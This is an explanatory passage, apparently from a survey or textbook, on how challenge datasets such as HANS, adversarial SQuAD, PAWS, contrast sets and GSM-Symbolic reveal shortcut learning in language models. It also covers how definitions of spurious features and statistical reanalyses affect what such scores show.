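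HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. One subsequence template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. For example, it produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran". Each template produces 1,000 examples, so HANS has 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all, half of them entailments.

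Templates also made it possible to remove other clues. If a test paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read. HANS therefore uses nouns such as "judge", "actor" and "doctor", which are plausible subjects or objects of the verbs around them.

McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction they needed. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but it would be unfair to expect a model to get this right if its training data only used "believed" with a noun phrase as its object, as in "I believed the man".

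HANS counts both of MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels as non-entailment, because the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, so the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is neutral on a strict reading. But the premise suggests that he didn't, so many annotators would choose contradiction.

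### How models trained on MNLI did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads a sentence as a sequence; SPINN, which builds a sentence's meaning from its parse tree; and BERT, then one of the strongest models on MNLI. The figures below are accuracies in percent.

| Model | MNLI | Heuristic right: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Heuristic wrong: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
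|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

All four models were nearly perfect where the heuristic gives the right answer and mostly below 10% where it doesn't. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would show the same pattern on HANS, but it would get only about 35% on MNLI, far below these models' scores. Their preference for "entailment" must depend on something in the HANS pairs, and shared words are the obvious candidate.

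The examples were not too hard for people. Three linguists who did not know the dataset averaged 97% accuracy, and 95 crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the heuristics probably didn't cause their mistakes.

BERT's averages hide large differences between templates. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs that only swapped subject and object. It correctly predicted about half the time that a clause after a word like "if" or "unless" may not be true, but it never did so for the other clause in such sentences. For example, given "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned", it always predicted that the doctors had resigned.

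BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the training data, because MNLI contains too little evidence that the distinction matters for entailment.

### Training on HANS-like examples

To test whether better training data would fix the problem, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and retrained the models. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on nearly every part of HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84%. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the lexical-overlap non-entailments right, as expected, because it can't use word order.

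These scores could come from learning the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues left six of the thirty templates out of the added data, trained the models and tested them on those six. They did this five times with different templates. BERT often did much better on non-entailment templates left out of its training. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%, and on pairs such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker" from 22% to 98%.

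Some of this was overcorrection. In one of the five runs, the added data contained no examples of inferring the clause after a word like "because" or "unless". Before the extra training, BERT was right on all the "because" pairs, where the clause is true, and on half of the "unless" pairs, where it may not be. Afterwards, it almost always answered that the clause did not follow, so it was right on 3% of the "because" pairs and 100% of the "unless" pairs, and its average on the two fell from 75% to about 52%. Similarly, when the added data included only passive premises that do not entail their hypotheses, BERT's accuracy on passive premises that do entail them dropped from 100% to 0%.

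The extra training also helped somewhat outside HANS. Another team's test pairs a comparison, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with its reverse. On these pairs, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. HANS sentences are mostly short, which may explain the difference.

### Distractors, word order and minimal edits

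Challenge datasets can also be made without templates, by editing existing examples. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to SQuAD passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. In their main example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence gives the jersey number of a different quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The correct answer stays the same, but a model that selects a name near words like those in the question will pick the wrong one. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, fell from 75% to 36%. For each question, Jia and Liang used whichever of several candidate sentences lowered the model's score most, so the drop is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical distractor.

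PAWS, which Zhang, Baldridge and He introduced in 2019, tests whether models can recognise paraphrases without relying on shared words. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. PAWS has 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, only some of which are paraphrases. Models trained on existing paraphrase datasets scored below 40% on PAWS, and adding PAWS examples to their training data raised this to 85%.

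*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) proposed *contrast sets*, which, unlike both of these designs, don't require a suspected shortcut. Experts change a few words in an ordinary test example, usually so that the correct label changes too. When the label does change, a model that relies only on features the edit left alone will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. These results show that BERT sometimes relied on something other than the words that determine the correct label, but they don't identify what it was.

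*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduces CenterBench, a newer dataset that reverses this approach by keeping the grammar the same and changing how plausible the sentence is. Its 9,720 test items are based on sentences with nested clauses. Some sentences describe likely events, and others have the same structure but describe skunks that roar or mailmen who prescribe medicine. A model that works out who did what from the grammar should do equally well on both, so the gap between its two scores measures how far it relies on plausibility.

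### Dividing an existing validation set

Researchers can also look for a shortcut without writing any new examples. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, apply a method from earlier work to question answering:

1. They divide the in-distribution validation set into examples that a given shortcut would solve and examples that it would not.
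2. They measure the model's accuracy on each part.
3. They calculate the relative drop, (A₁ − A₂) / A₁, where A₁ is the accuracy on the first part and A₂ the accuracy on the second.

One shortcut is to choose an answer close to words from the question. It would solve the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" if the passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", because the answer, "gravity", is close to "falls". It would not solve a question whose answer is three sentences away from any of the question's words. Other shortcuts include choosing an answer of typical length and choosing a name of the type the question asks for.

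A model with 90% accuracy on the first part and 72% on the second has a relative drop of 20%. RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained model similar to BERT, had an average relative drop of only 3.2% across the shortcuts after training on SQuAD. The NLI model DIIN had a relative drop of about 22% between the Easy and Hard parts of SNLI described earlier, where the "shortcut" was a whole classifier that saw only the hypothesis.

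A divided validation set consists of real examples from the same source, labeled by the same convention. But this method works only if a program can apply the shortcut and the set has enough examples that the shortcut gets wrong. MNLI has too few of these for the HANS heuristics, so McCoy and colleagues had to write their own. The two parts may also differ in difficulty for other reasons, such as passage length, whereas someone writing templates can control these differences.

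### Why researchers use these sets beside natural data

A challenge dataset narrows down the cause of a model's errors more than a test under covariate shift does. Low accuracy on tweets could come from slang, short texts or different labelling, but a score of 0% on subject-object swaps suggests a problem with how the model uses word order, so developers can see what kind of training example to add.

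Detecting a shortcut also takes few examples because the expected effect is large. On a task with two equally likely answers, a model that guesses has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at most 2 out of 20 right. Natural shifts often produce much smaller effects, such as a drop in accuracy from 90% to 88%, which takes about 2,000 examples in each test set to detect with reasonable confidence.

The score from guessing is also known in advance. If the HANS sentences are too difficult for a model and it guesses between the two labels, it will get about 50% on each part. BERT's 4% on the subsequence non-entailments is much worse than that, so random errors can't explain it. On natural data, the expected score is often unclear.

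### Whether the original failures persist

Small models fine-tuned on MNLI do rely on the suspected shortcut. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that BERT's accuracy over ten runs averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. BERT answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the HANS pairs. Since half of the pairs are entailments, these figures imply that it was right on about 97% of the entailments and only about 7% of the non-entailments. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% accuracy for ordinary BERT on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. A training method that searches for shortcuts and reduces the model's reliance on them raised this to 54% on average, but results varied widely between runs.

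Large prompted models have mostly stopped failing in this way, but it took several years. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes an early model with 530 billion parameters. It scored 51.6% on HANS with no solved examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several. These examples never came from the same template as the test pair. When Smith and colleagues allowed examples from the same template, accuracy rose substantially as they added more, much as BERT had improved most reliably on templates from its training data.

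Part of the model's difficulty came from how it answered rather than from grammar. Without examples, it put only 70% of its probability on the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", and strongly preferred one of them. With two examples, it put 100% on the permitted answers, and the preference weakened. Smith and colleagues reached 78.6% by also adjusting how much more probable one answer had to be to count as the model's choice.

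Later models did better, though unevenly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several on 3,000 pairs for each heuristic, both without examples and with three examples from MNLI. These are the results on the pairs where the heuristic is wrong:

| Model | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 100 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
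| GPT-4, MNLI examples | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MNLI examples | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, MNLI examples | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 handled word order almost perfectly but still accepted about a quarter of the false subsequences. Putting three ordinary MNLI examples in the prompt made Llama 2 70B do worse than BERT. Solved examples had helped Megatron-Turing NLG, but those came from HANS and so included pairs that contradict the heuristics. Three random MNLI pairs are very unlikely to include such a pair. A few examples in a prompt seem able to bring back the failure in a weaker model without changing its parameters.

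Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that other models of the same period also depended on examples. The base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which had no training to follow instructions, did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one. The researchers found little or no HANS text in the pretraining data of two similar models they had trained themselves, which suggests that those two models had not seen the answers. But the search looked for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words), so it could have missed the many HANS sentences that are shorter.

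In Min and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS with or without examples, which is better than the crowd workers' 76% but well below the linguists' 97%. It scored 91% on MNLI without examples. GPT-4 averaged about 90% over both HANS labels in the 2024 study, but the prompts differed, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87% while its MNLI score fell to 75%. The model became more inclined to answer "no", which helps on HANS if the errors are mostly false entailments. An overall HANS score can therefore improve without the model understanding grammar any better, so it is best to report the two labels separately.

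Few HANS scores exist for the strongest recent models because their developers rarely test them on NLI. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major large language model whose release paper had reported an NLI score.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, which leaves the correct label unchanged, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The drop fits the old association between negation and contradiction, but much of it may be due to the strangeness of the text, because adding phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", also lowered accuracy to 67.4%.

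*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI pairs and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. A model that had learned MNLI's artefacts should keep more of its advantage, since clues such as negation survive the deletion. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI kept 72%, compared with 56% for GPT-4o and 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, RoBERTa kept the least, at 19%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two prompted models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, may rely less than RoBERTa on artefacts particular to MNLI, but they can still often choose the expected label when much of the meaning is gone.

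## What a challenge-dataset score can and cannot show

GPT-4 accepted about a quarter of the HANS examples in which the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise but does not follow from it. Researchers need further assumptions about the feature being tested, the training data and the choice of examples to conclude from such a result that the model has a defect, or that language models in general share it.

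### When a feature counts as spurious

Anyone who builds a challenge dataset assumes that a model shouldn't rely on the feature the dataset targets. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, make this assumption about every individual word. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label, so that p(y|xᵢ) is uniform over the labels for every feature xᵢ. They argue that language understanding is such a task, which makes even the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews spurious. "Amazing" can be sarcastic or negated, so a competent reader judges the whole review.

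Suppose a feature would occur equally often with two labels, but the people collecting the data discard a fraction r of the examples that combine it with the first label. The second label's share of the remaining examples with that feature is then 1/(2 − r), or 67% if r is one half. Collecting more data the same way does not shrink this bias. It only makes the bias easier to detect, as the test statistic shows:

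z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the label's observed share among n occurrences of a word and p₀ is its share if the word carried no information. With three labels, a word that occurs with one of them 36% of the time has a z of 0.6 after 100 occurrences and 5.7 after 10,000. In SNLI, even "for" and "to" correlate detectably with the neutral label.

Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this criterion mixes two properties. A feature is *informative* if it predicts the label. The label is *invariant* to a feature if changing the feature would not change the label. Suppose 80% of reviews that mention pizza are positive. "Pizza" is then informative, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. This is the usual kind of spurious correlation, and it will probably fail among reviewers who dislike pizza.

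Conversely, if "was delicious", "was disappointing", "wasn't delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common, no single word predicts the sentiment, yet changing either word reverses it. This requires reviewers to negate half their sentences. If positive and negative opinions are equally common but reviewers of both kinds negate only a tenth of their sentences, "delicious" goes with a positive opinion 90% of the time. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations, and that researchers need knowledge of the task.

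Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two quantities from the theory of causation. Let Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) be the label an example would have if someone set feature i to xᵢ and left the other features, X₋ᵢ, alone. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing the feature would change the label:

PN = p(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y).

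The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

PS = p(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y).

They average both over contexts and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They concede that this makes almost every feature in language somewhat spurious, and suggest exempting those with a high PS.

One of their examples has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary for that label. It is not sufficient, because adding "not" to a hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction. If the premise is "The judge called the lawyer", both "The judge was tired" and "The judge was not tired" are neutral. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the review's sentiment label.

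The three definitions disagree about "not":

| Definition of a spurious feature | "Spielberg", if 80% of reviews with it are positive | "Not", if it predicts contradiction | "Not", if it is equally common with every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label on its own (Gardner and colleagues) | Spurious | Spurious | Not spurious |
| Predicts the label, but changing it would not change the label (the causal view in Eisenstein) | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
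| Does not reliably produce the label when added (Joshi and colleagues) | Spurious and irrelevant | Spurious but necessary | Spurious but necessary |

The causal verdict is too lenient for a dataset like SNLI, because crowd workers' habit of negating the premise strengthens the correlation between "not" and contradiction. The most useful distinction for testing is between irrelevant features, which a good model should ignore, and necessary features, which it has to use.

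### Two tests of word overlap

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes *invariance tests*, which change something that should not affect the label, from *sensitivity tests*, which make the smallest change that should flip it. Researchers can use an invariance test to check whether a model relies on a director's name, but not whether it relies on "not", because a good model should often change its answer when that word is removed. To find out whether a model relies on "not" alone, they have to keep the word and change its context, which can create other problems.

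Joshi and colleagues found that two tests of word overlap gave very different results for models fine-tuned on MNLI. On the non-entailments in HANS, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and BERT 12.9%. On MNLI non-entailments in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise, the models scored 93.6% and 82.5%, respectively. Joshi and colleagues warn that HANS uses constructions rare in MNLI, so a low score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

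There is another likely reason for the difference. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs grouped by overlap:

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Accuracy on entailments (%) | Accuracy on non-entailments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
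| Above 0%, under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

BERT's accuracy on non-entailments collapsed only when every hypothesis word was in the premise. A single new word, such as "women" where the premise has "men", often reveals that the hypothesis doesn't follow. HANS contains only pairs with full overlap, whereas the MNLI subset also includes pairs with a new word. Because people wrote SNLI's sentences, the SNLI result also shows that the failure isn't limited to HANS's templates.

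### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail because it cannot handle a construction or because its training data contained too few examples. In the HANS augmentation experiment, extra examples helped BERT far more than the model that ignores word order. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, made this kind of comparison into a general method:

1. Train a model on the original dataset and test it on both the original and the challenge test sets.
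2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, until accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the new data.
3. Test the model on both test sets again.

If the challenge score rises close to the original one and the original score holds, they blame a lack of variety in the original training data. If neither score changes, they blame the model. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, for example in their label frequencies or artefacts.

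They applied the method to five "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues had built for NLI models, and to the SQuAD passages with distractor sentences. They used two older neural networks for each task.

| Challenge set | What it contains | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Gap closes, original score holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Gap closes, original score holds |
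| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs about quantities | Gap closes, original score falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A distractor sentence added to the passage | About 60% of the gap closes, original score falls |

On the word overlap and negation sets, a network called ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap. That is less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set, so the original failure probably didn't reflect a deep limitation. But ESIM may have just learned to ignore the phrase "and false is not true" rather than learned to handle negation.

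Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning ESIM on 100 numerical reasoning examples closed the gap between its scores on the original and challenge test sets. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. About 35% of the hypotheses in the challenge dataset contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those examples are labeled neutral. Three simple rules are enough to score above 80%. Adversarial SQuAD has a similar weakness. The distractor is always the last sentence, so a model can improve by ignoring that sentence.

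When neither score changes, the cause is also uncertain. A few hundred examples may be too few, and continued training might work with different settings. On the length mismatch set, ESIM was only 2.5 points below its score on the original test set before the continued training, so it had little to gain. Researchers also learn little from the method if nearly all challenge examples have the same label, because the model can just learn to give that label.

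Larger pretrained models can show the same conflict between datasets. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) took a RoBERTa-large model trained to judge statements about tables and fine-tuned it on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model then did better on altered examples but worse on the original test sets.

### When the training data permit more than one rule

If a shortcut and the intended rule both fit the training data, a model that learns the shortcut makes no errors on those data. The intended rule is then *underdetermined*, meaning that the examples do not single it out.

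Gardner and colleagues explain why this is likely in language. They describe each text by a set of yes-or-no features and call two texts neighbours if they differ in exactly one. The *sensitivity* of a labelling rule is the largest number of neighbours of any one text that have a different label from it. Rules for understanding language should have high sensitivity, since one word can reverse a meaning. But with 50 features and 100,000 texts drawn at random from all possible combinations of features, the expected number of neighbouring pairs is about 0.0002. The data would almost never show the effect of a single change, so a rule that ignores most small changes could fit them perfectly. If the learning algorithm is biased towards simple rules, it will tend to learn such a rule.

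Close pairs are more common in real texts than they would be if features combined at random. Even so, MNLI's training set contains only 261 examples that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. Contrast sets help because each edited example is close to its original.

People who have never trained on MNLI do well on HANS, but they have used language all their lives. A network trained only on MNLI has no other evidence, so we can infer little from its failure about whether networks of that kind can learn English grammar. BERT was pretrained on much more text, but its failure is also better evidence of which rule fine-tuning on MNLI favours than of what BERT can learn. The failure still matters to anyone who uses the fine-tuned model. A prompted model's failure is harder to attribute to underdetermination, because the prompt can state the intended rule.

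### Why a high score does not rule out shortcuts

A challenge dataset can only reveal shortcuts that its designers suspected or happened to include. HANS contains no pairs with low word overlap, so it could not reveal a second problem that Rajaee and colleagues found in such pairs. On SNLI pairs with some overlap but less than 20%, BERT got 96.7% of the non-entailments right but only 55.5% of the entailments. They call this the *reverse* word-overlap bias.

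Some of those errors may occur because the examples are hard. To see that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", a model has to know that grass usually grows outdoors, and a model without that knowledge could reasonably answer "non-entailment". But a perfect HANS score would not show whether a model makes these errors, whatever their cause.

Rajaee and colleagues also tested training methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. One trains the model further on *forgettable* examples, which a simple word-based model never learned or learned and then forgot. Another, *product of experts*, combines the main model's predictions during training with those of a weak model that has learned the shortcuts, so training pushes the main model less toward learning them.

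| BERT's training | HANS entailments (%) | HANS non-entailments (%) | HANS overall (%) | WANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 56.9 |
| Forgettable examples | 91.8 | 55.9 | 73.8 | 59.0 |
| Product of experts | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 71.6 |

Product of experts raised accuracy on HANS non-entailments by 33 points but lowered it on entailments by 27, so the overall gain was only 3 points. Much of the apparent improvement came from answering "entailment" less often. At the extreme, a model that answers "non-entailment" whenever the hypothesis is made entirely of the premise's words would get all the HANS non-entailments right and all the entailments wrong. It would have replaced one shortcut with its opposite, yet it would score perfectly on a test without entailments. Neither method did much to reduce the reverse bias at low overlap.

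Testing on a second challenge set can show whether an improvement is more general. Training on forgettable examples produced the best HANS score but added only 2 points on WANLI, one of the NLI test sets in BOSS, whereas product of experts added almost 15. The larger gain suggests that the model trained with product of experts learned something useful beyond HANS. Some of the gain may also come from answering "entailment" less often, but the overall WANLI accuracy is not enough to tell whether it does.

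### Examples chosen because a model fails on them

Some test sets contain only examples that a particular model got wrong, so that model scores 0% on them. Suppose it and a second model both have 90% accuracy on ordinary data, and the second model shares half of the first model's errors. The second model scores 50% on the test set and looks much better. If the examples had come from the second model's errors, the ranking would be reversed.

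Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, concludes that absolute scores on datasets built from a target model's errors are meaningless as measures of ability. Someone could build such a dataset for any model that ever makes a mistake, and models similar to the target will also do badly on it. A careful human annotator who sometimes disagrees with the majority would likewise score 0% on a test made of only those cases.

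ANLI, another test set in BOSS, consists of examples that crowd workers wrote while interacting with a model and trying to make it fail. Bowman found a paper that cited ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation. Such datasets are still useful for finding weaknesses, but Bowman leaves open whether they are suitable for comparing models. A comparison is easiest to defend if none of the models is the one the workers tried to fool, or closely resembles it.

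### Old failures and current models

Bowman uses *underclaiming* for statements that make current systems seem less capable than they are. His main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment with distractor sentences. The best model in that experiment had an F1 score of 81 on ordinary SQuAD and 39 on the harder of two distractor sets. By 2019, XLNet scored 89 and 69 on the same two sets, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

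Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Careful analysis takes time, but readers of the literature will therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. The difference between old and new models can be large. On a common-sense test with few training examples, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

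He argues that underclaiming also weakens warnings about real harms. If a company sees that its system works, it has little reason to trust researchers who say the system doesn't understand language, and it may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Underestimating current systems also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable ones.

The age of a failure is not evidence that newer models have overcome it. If nobody has repeated the test on them, we don't know whether they still fail. A statement such as "BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI in 2019, failed on subject-object swaps" remains true, but the broader claim "language models cannot use word order" went out of date when GPT-4 scored 100% on the lexical overlap non-entailments.

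### What changed in GSM-Symbolic

Researchers who alter one property of a test usually attribute any change in score to that property. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) relied on this reasoning in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study of mathematical problem-solving. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 variants of each, for 5,000 questions in all. A model that can solve the original problem should also solve its variants, unless it memorised the original or relied on familiar patterns.

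Most of the 25 models scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, and Gemma2-9b-it from 87% to 79.1%. Scores fell less for the strongest models, from 95% to 94.9% for GPT-4o and from 96% to 92.7% for o1-preview. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

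Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, pointed out that the new numbers were also larger. In the paper's own example, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it cannot generate the original question. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although one template can't show how much arithmetic contributed to the drop on the other 99.

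The original score is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's original score of 88% has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes its score on the variants. The significance test in *GSM-Symbolic* treated the original score as exact. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for its uncertainty, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Pooling results from seven models gave weak evidence of a general decline.

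Two of those four significant differences are also doubtful because the published results appear to contain a copying error. They list exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although the two models' scores on the 100 originals differ by 17 points. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have identical results on the variants, although their scores on the originals differ by 13 points. The apparent error affects Gemma-7b, one of the three models that did worse, and Llama3-8b, the one that did better.

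In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who truly understands a question should answer every variant correctly, so answers should not be treated as chance events. They also reported that 98.9% of Gemma2-9b-it's written calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four independent calculations, this difference in accuracy would lower the model's score by about 2 points, much less than the 8-point drop they observed.

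Scores also varied when only the names changed, which larger numbers cannot explain. But in that experiment, the original score was much closer to the average score on the variants. The clearest drop came when the numbers changed, and difficulty with arithmetic could have contributed to it.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounts for the fact that each original shares a template with its 50 variants:

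log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + c × γ + uₜ.

Here *variant* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and uₜ is the difficulty of template t. The number load γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. It is 5.1 for the toy problem, which has 62, 31, 8 and 9, and 7.6 for a variant with 300, 60, 50 and 40.

Without γ in the formula, and before any correction for testing many models, eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect of the new versions. One was Phi-3.5-mini, whose drop had not been significant when Ivanova and colleagues compared overall scores. When γ was added, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight. The models without a significant effect may still have had a drop, because 100 templates may be too few to detect a small one.

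Długosz and colleagues also changed the prompt to look for causes. For the small model Phi-2, the drop persisted when they reworded the solved examples but disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. They could explain the drops of Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral only by patterns learned from training data. The original hypothesis may therefore hold for some models but not others.

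The evidence is stronger for GSM-NoOp, a version of the test that adds an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse on this version than on the originals. On GSM-NoOp, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%.

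A remark added to a problem as irrelevant information may also change how a reader interprets the question. For example, one problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. A reader who assumes that every condition in a question matters might subtract the donated items, so the models' errors may partly reflect a different convention for reading word problems.

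All these results come from models of 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 reanalysis covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Today's best models are far better at mathematics, but their progress on GSM-NoOp is hard to measure exactly because Apple, where most of the researchers worked, did not release the questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest with models from 2026, had to use new distractors written with Claude Opus 4.6, so a higher score could come from easier distractors as well as better models.

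## Whether out-of-distribution scores agree with each other and with reliance on shortcuts

Researchers can't test a model on every kind of text it will process, so they use a few OOD datasets to stand in for the rest. This is reasonable only if results on one dataset carry over to others. Does a model's ID accuracy predict its OOD accuracy? Do different OOD datasets rank the same models in the same order? Do the highest-ranked models rely least on shortcuts? A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

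### The near-linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared ID and OOD accuracy for more than 3,000 image classifiers, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. When they plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, the points lay close to a line on most of their datasets. A line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) and a remake of its test set. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

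The line is straight only when both axes are rescaled. Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This *probit* scale turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a gain of one percentage point covers more of the scale near 100% than near 50%. Suppose the line passes through 0 with a slope of 0.7. A model with 90% ID accuracy should then have an OOD accuracy of 81.5%, and one with 95% should have 87.5%. Both models lose a predictable amount of accuracy, and the better one stays ahead.

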